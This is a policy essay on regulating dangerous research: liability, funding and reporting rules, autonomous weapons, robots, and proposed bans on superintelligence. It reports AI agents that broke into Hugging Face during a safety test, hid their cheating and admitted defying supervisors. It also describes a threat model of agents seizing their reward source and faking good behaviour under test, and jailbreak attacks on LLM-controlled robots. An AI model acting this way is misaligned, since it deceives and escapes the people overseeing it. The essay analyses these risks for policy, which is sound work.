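A liability rule needs a victim who can show who caused the harm, which can be hard even after an ordinary accident. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains from a research site at Pirbright in England. Farquhar and colleagues report that nobody could show which party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. The law professor Margot Kaminski notes in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI harms tend to affect many people at once, have causes that are hard to prove, and may not have happened yet when someone wants to sue.

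In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

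The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and does not require proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A maker is not liable if it shows that it had not put the product on the market or into service, so accidents at the research stage fall mainly under national laws, most of which require proof of fault. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done little to change this, because it also relied on fault.

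### Rules on money, publication and reporting

Funding conditions are cheap to enforce, since a funder can refuse to pay, but they miss privately funded work, including most frontier AI research.

Publication limits apply after research has produced a result but before others can copy it. A journal can refuse a paper, or a government can require an export licence before publication, as the Dutch government did in 2012 for Fouchier's work on H5N1. Journals are a weak check, though. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals cited by Farquhar and colleagues, none reported having refused a submission on security grounds. AI researchers usually post their papers online before any journal sees them, so a limit would have to apply to the laboratory. It would work better for model files and working code than for ideas, which other researchers may soon rediscover.

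A reporting duty leaves research unrestricted but requires developers to tell the authority what is happening. It needs a definition of reportable events that includes near misses, staff who read the reports, and some protection for people who report their own mistakes. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if they report it to a confidential system within ten days. Developers cannot report problems they have not noticed. Reporting alone also does not stop dangerous work, so the authority needs the power to act on what it learns.

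Some writers want governments to pay for safe research instead of regulating the dangerous kind. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, to fund several teams working on safe AGI and drop those that made little progress. Others want safety research to advance faster than research on new capabilities, but it is hard to tell which work is which. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products.

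Funding alternatives to a dangerous method can make a later ban much less disruptive by giving people something else to use, as the substitutes for CFCs did. But it does not stop anyone who prefers the dangerous method.

### Five tests for choosing

The tests below draw on the ways these instruments succeed and fail. No statute sets them out in this form.

| Test | If the answer favours a ban | If it does not |
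|---|---|---|
| Can the law define the forbidden act? | Researchers can tell in advance what is illegal | Use a licence or a review board, which can judge each case |
| How much benefit would a ban lose? | Little: few people need the result, or a substitute exists | Prefer a licence, or a pause with a realistic end |
| Can inspectors detect a breach? | Yes, from equipment, purchases, records or visits | Control the inputs and protect whistleblowers before relying on a ban |
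| Will the work move elsewhere? | Unlikely, or the rule still protects people nearby | Seek an agreement with other countries and keep domestic rules narrow |
| Would a weaker measure reduce the risk enough? | No | Use the weaker measure |

A regulator should not add up the answers like points, because some can rule out a ban on their own. The last test is one of these, and EU law requires much the same comparison under the Charter. Another is whether the law can define the banned act. If it can't, nobody would know how to obey the ban, however dangerous the research. The answers on benefit, detection and movement are matters of degree. If inspectors would catch only half the breaches, a ban may still be worthwhile for extremely dangerous research, but for moderately dangerous research it might only restrict honest laboratories.

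Judging whether a safeguard reduces the risk "enough" also requires a figure for the highest tolerable risk. The legislature should set that figure, since it is a judgement about values. In the robot chemist example, a lock that cuts the chance of a release from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 passes if the legislature will tolerate 1 in 50,000 and fails if it will tolerate only 1 in a million.

The instruments can also be combined. A licence is easier to enforce if suppliers must report large purchases, and insurance can encourage a licensed laboratory to do better than its licence requires.

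### Exempting safety research without emptying the rule

A ban on dangerous capabilities can stop the research that protects people from them. Engineers have to attack a robot chemist's safety lock to find out whether it works. If the law forbids this, criminals may find the flaws first. But an exemption for anything a developer calls safety research would cover almost any project, because nearly every developer can claim to be studying risk.

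The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by limiting quantities and places as well as purposes. A country may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks. Only approved facilities may make them, except that laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. Inspectors can measure a quantity much more easily than they can judge a chemist's motives. The Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limits, which makes its exemption for peaceful work easier to abuse.

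An exemption for testing the lock could copy this approach:

- The researchers use a harmless chemical that needs similar steps, unless they can show that only the real one would answer their question.
- An authority independent of the laboratory approves each project and sets limits on the quantity made and the capability of the model.
- The tests run on an isolated network that outside experts have checked.
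- The laboratory may not use the tested system or its data in a product.
- Permission ends with the project, and the researchers report both their results and any escape or accident.

The condition on products is the hardest to enforce, because engineers will remember what they learned, but it still removes the main commercial reason to disguise product development as safety work. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a safety test, which is a good reason to insist on isolation.

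However, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) describes sealed hardware as a stopgap that might fail against a system much more intelligent than its guards. An exemption that relies on containment should therefore cover only tests on systems that the laboratory can expect to contain, and should not allow anyone to build the most dangerous system in order to study it.

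### A robotics project that changes its verdict

A company might propose to clean up old mines with robots that extract metal from the waste, use it to make parts and assemble copies of themselves. Each new robot would still need a control chip, which the company would buy from a factory and keep in a locked store. The design is far beyond current technology, but a regulator could face a proposal for it.

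If each robot made one copy a month, a single robot would become more than 200 within eight months. If the company had only 200 chips, growth would stop at 200 robots. The regulator worries that the company might buy more chips than it can supervise, or that robots might wander off and damage nearby land.

If the engineers found a way for the robots to make a crude control circuit from the mine waste, the robots would no longer need anything from people. At the same rate of growth, one robot would become about 16.8 million in two years if it found enough material.

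| Test | Robots need supplied chips | Robots make every part |
|---|---|---|
| Can the law define the forbidden act? | Yes: running more robots than the permit allows | Yes: building a machine that can copy itself entirely from materials found outdoors |
| How much benefit would a ban lose? | A lot: cheap cleaning of polluted land | Little: the robots that need chips do the same job |
| Can inspectors detect a breach? | Yes: they can count chips and robots | Partly: a prototype is visible, but much of the design work is not |
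| Will the work move elsewhere? | Probably, if there is a ban | Possibly, and the machines could spread across borders |
| Would a weaker measure be enough? | Yes: a limit on chips stops the growth | No: a single escape could be impossible to reverse |
| Verdict | Licence with a limit on chips and a duty to report missing robots | Ban on building the complete machine, with research on separate parts still allowed |

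A reporting duty alone would be too weak for the first design, because the company could report honestly while its fleet grew out of control. A ban would be excessive, because the limit on chips deals with the danger with few drawbacks. A licence for the second design would rely on containment never failing, and the company could clean the mines without taking that risk. Banning the second design would not protect Europe from a machine built abroad, so the EU would also need to seek an agreement with other countries.

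The company might reach the second design by accident while trying to save money on chips. The original licence should therefore require the company to stop and tell the authority as soon as a robot makes a working control circuit, before anyone puts that circuit into another robot.

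## Judging research on autonomous weapons and other robots

Drones that carry explosives and robots that fold laundry often use much the same software. Autonomous weapons made the screen's short list only where they could attack people in large numbers, and most other robots were left off. A regulator therefore needs to know which weapons could cause a catastrophe and whether a rule can stop them without stopping ordinary robotics.

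Armies already use a lot of autonomy. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres, and that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Neither counts as an autonomous weapon here if a person chose the target or approved the strike.

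It is less clear how common fully autonomous attacks are. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armed forces have used them in a few conflicts but not widely. Outsiders often cannot check whether an attack was fully autonomous, because public information does not always show how much a person was involved, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

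### Routes to mass death

The most direct way autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe is by letting very few people carry out a huge attack. If every drone needs a pilot, an army that wants to launch 100,000 at once has to train 100,000 pilots, and some of them may refuse to attack civilians. If the drones choose their own targets, a few dozen people could launch them all. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 depended on a very large number of people willing to kill, but a genocide carried out with autonomous weapons might not.

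If one drone in five killed someone, killing a million people would take five million drones, which would cost €2.5 billion at €500 each. A large state could afford this, and Ukraine made more than a million small drones in 2024. A criminal group could not, but it might buy a few hundred and kill dozens of people. According to Mother Jones, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, warned that individuals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Such easy access is a good reason to worry about murder and terrorism, but a weaker reason to expect a catastrophe.

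The speed of autonomous weapons could also lead to catastrophe. If two armies let machines return fire automatically, a mistake could grow into a battle before any commander understands it. Something similar happened on the US stock market in May 2010, when automated trading helped to push share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. Nobody has the authority to suspend a fight between two enemy armies the way an exchange can suspend trading. A clash between drone patrols would probably stay small, but it would be far more dangerous if the machines attacked something a nuclear-armed state relied on, such as its radar or submarines.

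AI could also affect nuclear decisions directly. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm. A machine that relied on the same satellites might have passed the warning on as genuine.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command and communications, including any AI in them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons,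 so a vote against the resolution does not show that a country wants machines to make those decisions.

An AI model that only analyses radar data could contribute to a nuclear war even with people in control, because a president with ten minutes to respond may approve whatever the warning system recommends.

### Objections that apply to a single weapon

Most of the campaign against autonomous weapons is based on concerns other than catastrophic risk. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability. These objections apply even to a single sentry gun that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle. The person who switched it on may not have known whom it would shoot, or when, and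 a court may struggle to hold anyone responsible.

The statement also quotes a Human Rights Watch official on "existential dangers", but the harms it lists would not lead to mass death unless an army used the weapons in enormous numbers or near nuclear forces. Those harms may still justify a ban, because a legislature can forbid a weapon for being cruel or unjust without claiming that it could cause a catastrophe.

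What a rule should say depends on the reason for the ban. Requiring a person to approve each attack makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it does little to limit the scale of attacks if one commander can approve 10,000 strikes by pressing a key. To prevent mass attacks, a rule might have to limit how many weapons one person can launch, or how long the weapons can operate. A rule on autonomy also wouldn't protect civilians from drones that people control. According to Mother Jones, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties recorded in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and only some of those drones were partly autonomous.

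### What the EU refuses to fund

The AI Act exempts purely military systems, but the European Parliament has asked for restrictions on autonomous weapons several times. In September 2018 it voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which called for a common EU position that would ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. According to Turek's *The European Defence Fund* (2024), the resolution also referred to the Parliament's earlier demands for an international ban on developing, producing and using weapons without such control.

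In 2021 the European Parliament said that autonomous weapons should be a last resort and were lawful only if a person could take over at any time (Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI*). In 2022 it called for talks on a binding treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. None of these resolutions is legally binding. The 2018 resolution goes furthest on research because it covers development.

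The Parliament did get one restriction into law. The European Defence Fund has about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the Fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over the choice of human targets and the decision to attack them. The Fund may still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

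The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomy only in the preamble. According to Turek, a lawyer at the Parliament writing in a personal capacity, the Parliament added the clause and negotiators then changed it. The Parliament's first version covered weapons without meaningful human control over attacks on "individual targets". The final version covers only strikes against humans, so a weapon that destroys unoccupied vehicles on its own can qualify for funding.

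The final version also requires only that control be *possible*, so a maker might satisfy it with an override button that no soldier has time to press. The 2018 resolution was stricter, asking for human control to continue "during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*).

The exception for defence is sensible because a system that shoots down incoming drones has to react within seconds. But the exception depends on what a system is for, and an interceptor that can find and chase a drone might be able to chase a person after some retraining.

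Applicants assess the ethics of their own projects. The Commission then screens the proposals with independent experts and must reject any that are ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, called the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and complained that the checks were not transparent. The objection is serious because a company decides how to describe its own weapon, but it does not prove that the fund has paid for a forbidden weapon.

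All 27 member states voted for the regulation, so governments that disagree about a treaty have accepted "meaningful human control" as a legal test. But they can still develop the excluded weapons with national money. The exclusion also expires with the fund at the end of 2027 unless legislators include it in the fund's replacement.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a wider rule for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on what an instrument might contain but not on whether it should be binding, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief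 urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on new rules, and about 100 countries wanted binding ones. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a treaty was still possible. But no state has accepted a new limit on its weapons or is bound to accept one in 2028.

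The United States, Russia and Israel led the opposition to binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States and Russia argue that the existing law of war is sufficient. It already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. WFTV reports that both countries are leading developers of AI weapons and want more freedom to build them.

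Turkey said the experts' report should not lead to a binding treaty, limit legitimate research or require states to share source code and training data, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the September meeting. But if states keep the code secret, inspectors will often be unable to tell whether a drone waits for a person's approval.

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger for ordinary attacks than for catastrophic ones. The law of war applies to each attack separately, so it barely addresses how many weapons one person should command, or the risk that two lawful defence systems trigger each other. The EU's governments evidently saw some gap. Turek points out that legislators added the clause on autonomous weapons even though the Defence Fund already excluded weapons forbidden by international law.

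Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Parties can also use procedural objections to obstruct talks. At a preparatory meeting, Russia agreed to the rules of procedure only on condition that campaign groups kept to their specialist subjects and made no accusations against states, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In November its objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Some observers therefore want talks outside the convention, which is how governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A treaty made that way could be stronger, but the countries that build most of the weapons could ignore it, as the United States and Russia did with the mine ban.

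### Research shared with civilian robots

A university team might write software that lets 200 drones search a forest for a lost walker. The drones have to navigate under trees without a satellite signal, recognise a human body and divide the area among themselves. An army needs all of these abilities to hunt soldiers in the same forest. The EU addressed this overlap in 2018, when it said that rules on autonomous weapons should not hamper civilian research (EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*).

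A rule on research would take effect earliest, but to stop the weapon it would also have to stop the research needed to search for the walker. Even the Defence Fund's clause covers only projects that develop the weapon itself, so separate projects on navigation, recognition and formation flying could each receive money.

A rule on weapons applies when someone combines these abilities with a warhead. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft by the same expert group, would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of war. It would have allowed them to keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. It did not mention research. This wording does not restrict civilian robotics, but it lets a state do all the difficult work lawfully and then begin production in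 a crisis.

A rule on how autonomous weapons are used puts no burden on researchers and can allow for context, such as whether civilians are nearby. It would restrain an army that intends to obey the law, but it would be nearly useless against a dictator or a group that had stolen the weapons, and they are the most likely to use them in a deliberate mass attack.

The chair of the expert group explained in September that its working definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so a company cannot avoid the definition by calling its product a surveillance drone. But the explanation also implies that a system may fall outside the definition if people have picked the specific group it attacks, such as one military formation. A thousand drones sent against a crowd that a commander had selected might then not count as autonomous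 weapons.

### General-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot takes instructions in ordinary language and uses an AI model to plan and carry out many different jobs. Most of its dangers are familiar from other machines. It may drop a kettle, fall on a child or crush a hand because it misunderstood a request. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires makers to assess such risks before they sell a robot.

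A robot controlled by an AI model may also agree to do something harmful. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) asked several language models to judge tasks for a robot. Models approved of taking away a disabled person's mobility aid, and some accepted threatening office workers with a kitchen knife. The models gave only written answers and are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about robots on sale today.

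Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on real robots in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. They used automated prompts to get around the language models' safeguards and made a robot dog carry out a mock bomb delivery. Such an attack could kill people, but it takes over only one robot at a time.

A flaw shared by many robots is more worrying, because the danger depends on how many robots a single attack can reach. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids, had a weakness in their Bluetooth set-up that let an attacker take full control of one robot, which could then infect others nearby. The possible harm was limited because only thousands of humanoids were sold each year. If ten million household robots shared such a flaw, and one in a hundred killed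 someone before anybody stopped it, 100,000 people would die.

### Verdicts and the arguments against them

| Test | Weapons that choose human targets | AI that can launch nuclear weapons | Navigation, perception and swarm research | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the law define the forbidden act? | Yes, by capability, though an update can add the capability later | Yes: a launch without a human decision | No: rescue drones use the same methods | Not usefully: the danger depends on strength, security and numbers |
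| How much benefit would a ban lose? | Disputed: some armies consider them essential | Little | A great deal | A great deal |
| Can inspectors detect a breach? | Partly: they can see factories and large orders, but not always the code | Hardly: states keep nuclear command secret | No | Mostly, by testing products |
| Will the work move elsewhere? | Yes, without a treaty | Only nuclear-armed states can do it | Yes | Yes |
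| Would a weaker measure be enough? | Not against a deliberate mass attack | No | Yes: control the step that adds a weapon | Yes, while fleets are small |
| Verdict | Ban on development | Ban on building or testing | No general restriction; review before arming | Product and cybersecurity law, with a trigger for large fleets |

The ban should cover building and testing complete weapons that choose human targets. Catastrophic risk alone would justify banning only those that a few people could launch in large numbers. But buyers could easily evade a numerical limit by placing several small orders, so banning the whole type is more practical. The ICRC (2026) proposes a similar prohibition on weapons designed or used to target people directly.

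The argument against this ban is strongest for countries that may have to fight Russia. If jamming cuts the link between pilots and drones, an army whose drones cannot find enemy soldiers on their own may lose to one whose drones can. Machines might also make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. The ban would still allow a pilot to choose a target before losing the link, and it would need to include the Defence Fund's exception for countermeasures. Those allowances might not be enough against a large invasion, so the law should require a review if an opponent starts using such weapons widely. Until then, the EU should keep its funding exclusion and press for a treaty.

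Autonomous defences against missiles and drones need rules on use rather than a ban on research. People should set where and when they operate. These systems can make fatal mistakes, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three crew members. Such a mistake could escalate a crisis between nuclear powers, which is an argument for tighter limits near their borders.

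The nuclear ban should cover any system that can launch without a human decision, because a false alarm would be enough for such a system to start a nuclear war. Defenders of automatic retaliation argue that it deters an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leadership first, and that leaders who trust it need not launch in a hurry. AI that only analyses warning data could be useful if people outside the team that built it test it and commanders also have independent sensors. The EU cannot impose any of this on France's arsenal, so the nuclear-armed states would have to agree to it themselves.

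The weakness of leaving navigation, perception and swarm research unrestricted is that once the difficult parts are public, a competent engineer may be able to combine them with a weapon in weeks. Requiring a review before a robot is armed would catch companies and universities but not a secret workshop. Authorities can do more to stop someone building these weapons in large numbers, by controlling explosives and watching for unusually large orders of drones.

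General-purpose robots can remain under product and cybersecurity law until one update system controls, say, a million machines strong enough to kill. The maker would then have to install a stop switch that software cannot override, send updates to a few robots first and report intrusions. The best objection is that a million homes and factories may depend on the robots by then, and makers cannot easily add a physical switch to machines they have already sold, so requiring it from the start would be cheaper. An AI system that had escaped human control could also use robots to do physical work without people's help, but whether that would be catastrophic depends much more on the system than on the robots.

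## Judging research towards superintelligence and self-improving AI

Nobody has built a superintelligent AI system, and most people who want to ban one think the ban must take effect before anyone does. A regulator would therefore have to restrict the research that leads to superintelligence without knowing exactly which research that is or how the finished system would behave.

### How people could lose control

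An AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and nobody can yet reliably identify a model's goals from those numbers or edit the numbers to give it a new goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bases the case for its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, on this fact. If training produces a system with goals its makers did not intend, they may find out only from what it does.

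Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, explained in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) why developers who can switch off a weak AI system might not be able to switch off a stronger one. Suppose a developer trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. The agent can earn reward by doing its job, but a sufficiently capable agent might collect more by taking control of whatever issues the reward and stopping people from interfering. Testing would not settle whether it will do this, because an agent that recognises the test may behave well until it ends, and a test that offers a real chance to seize control is too dangerous to run.

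The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that they tried to hide their cheating on the test and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This is good evidence that training can produce agents that work around their supervisors, but weak evidence that such agents could resist people who had noticed what they were doing.

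Automated AI research could increase the danger by leaving people less time to notice and correct a problem. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new generation of its model, and each generation makes research 50 per cent faster. The second generation would take 8 months and the third a little over 5. The sixth to tenth generations would take about four months altogether.

But research also needs experiments, which need chips. If six of the original 12 months go on training runs that better programming cannot shorten, no generation can take less than six months, and the sixth to tenth would together take about 32 months. So the speed of self-improvement depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no public evidence settles this.

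### What developers have measured

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. The share of code Claude wrote is a poor measure of research progress, because much of a company's code is routine.

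OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

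Both companies produced these figures themselves and have an interest in impressing investors. The figures are still reasonable evidence that AI systems now do a substantial amount of AI research. They do not show that the systems choose good research questions, or that each generation of models arrives much sooner than the last, as runaway self-improvement would require.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to forecast the next steps. One of its milestones is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. By November the group thought runaway self-improvement would probably begin in 2027. Such forecasts extend recent trends, so they could be badly wrong if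 computing power or human judgement limits progress.

### What each proposal would forbid

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is a moratorium, since it would end once those conditions were met. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, and its brevity probably helped. But an inspector could not enforce it, because it does not specify which research should stop or who would decide that a consensus exists.

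MIRI has drafted a treaty to supply the missing rules. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It is also below the roughly 4×10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, so the treaty would forbid companies from repeating some training they have already done.

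Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well, because more efficient methods would soon undermine a limit on computing power. Even at the slow rate of improvement that MIRI cites, a factor of three each year, four years of progress would let a training run of 10^24 operations match one that takes 8×10^25 today. The article covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
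- methods that would allow training outside monitored data centres
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. It could change the categories as the field developed. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The restrictions might end once researchers had a track record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

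Cohen and colleagues would bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, and would have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal has no end date, and regulators would have to decide which agents are too capable. The ban would not affect AI that recognises tumours or translates text. But since 2024, AI companies have put much of their effort into agents that work unaided for hours, so the ban would now restrict more of their main business than it would have then.

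The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a plan as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's core as a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions". Development would continue slowly in several companies and countries. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model.

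*Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in the safety of their systems. The plan has no fixed list of forbidden methods. A response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes a passage in which a training practice becomes illegal everywhere if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The response objects that this reduces the deal to a transparency mechanism. The rule would also be hard on companies, which could not know in advance what the governments would agree to ban.

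In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill included penalties of up to 20 years in prison and that several employees of leading AI companies supported it, but that it had poor prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress.

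The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill changed within three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the first definition might have banned a product already on sale. The later definition, in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

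Dario Amodei of Anthropic would forbid the least. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. Amodei's pause of 60 to 90 days after training would delay new models without banning any. In the EU, coordination on pace needs a legal basis because competition rules restrict agreements between companies to limit technical development.

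| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations and research leading towards superintelligence | Researchers can reliably align such systems, possibly after decades | A council of the United States and China, later perhaps others |
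| Cohen and colleagues | Building highly capable agents that plan over long periods | No end date | Regulators |
| AI Futures Project | Runaway self-improvement and practices that states agree are unsafe | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Mainly the United States and China |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | No end date for the ban; the pause ends when safety rules exist | Congress and a new US department |
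| Amodei's proposals | The pace of frontier development | No end date; 60 to 90 days after each training run | Companies at first, then governments |

### Three borderline projects

A university team might find a way to train language models with a third of the usual computing power. MIRI's draft is the only one of these proposals that clearly covers such work. The technical body would have to decide whether a saving of two-thirds "dramatically" reduces the resources needed, and could prohibit the team from publishing. MIRI's worry is reasonable because the method would help anyone training a dangerous model, but the method would also cut the cost of models for translation and medicine. The American bill would not treat the method as superintelligence, although its pause might stop a company from trying it on a large model.

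A medical model trained only to read scans would be legal under every proposal, and MIRI's draft encourages such work. A model that designs medicines is harder to judge. According to Roll Call, the American bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design chemical weapons. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic can help a chemist avoid poisons or find them. Read literally, the bill could ban that model even though it can do nothing else. That would be odd, because the bill's sponsor hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs.

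MIRI's draft poses a different problem for medicine because it would ban companies from training new general-purpose models above the limit, even if hospitals were the only customers. Hospitals could keep using existing models but would miss out on whatever better general models might have offered.

In the third project, safety researchers train a small model to lie so they can test their lie detector. The bill's precursor characteristics include deceiving humans, so it could ban the experiment unless the final text exempted it. MIRI's draft would allow training on this scale without approval. Cohen and colleagues would probably allow the experiment on a weak model but not on a highly capable planning agent, because they think building such an agent is already too dangerous.

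These cases suggest that forbidding an act, such as training above a stated size, works better than forbidding a level of intelligence. People can check the size of a training run before it starts, but they might disagree about whether a system exceeds human abilities "across most domains" even after months of tests.

### What inspectors could check

Scher, who works at MIRI, listed 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify restrictions on AI research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organisations known to do high-risk work, and five at monitored chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. These three and two of the others are ways to prevent violations rather than detect them.

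Large data centres are the easiest to check. In its draft treaty, MIRI judges that a site with more than 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. MIRI is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expects those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Once inspectors know about a data centre, they could review the code for each training run and look for unfamiliar methods.

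Known AI companies could host full-time inspectors, as every US nuclear power plant has done since 1978. Software could screen the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. The companies and inspectors would have to trust this software, and Scher warns that the AI doing the screening might be unreliable or open to manipulation.

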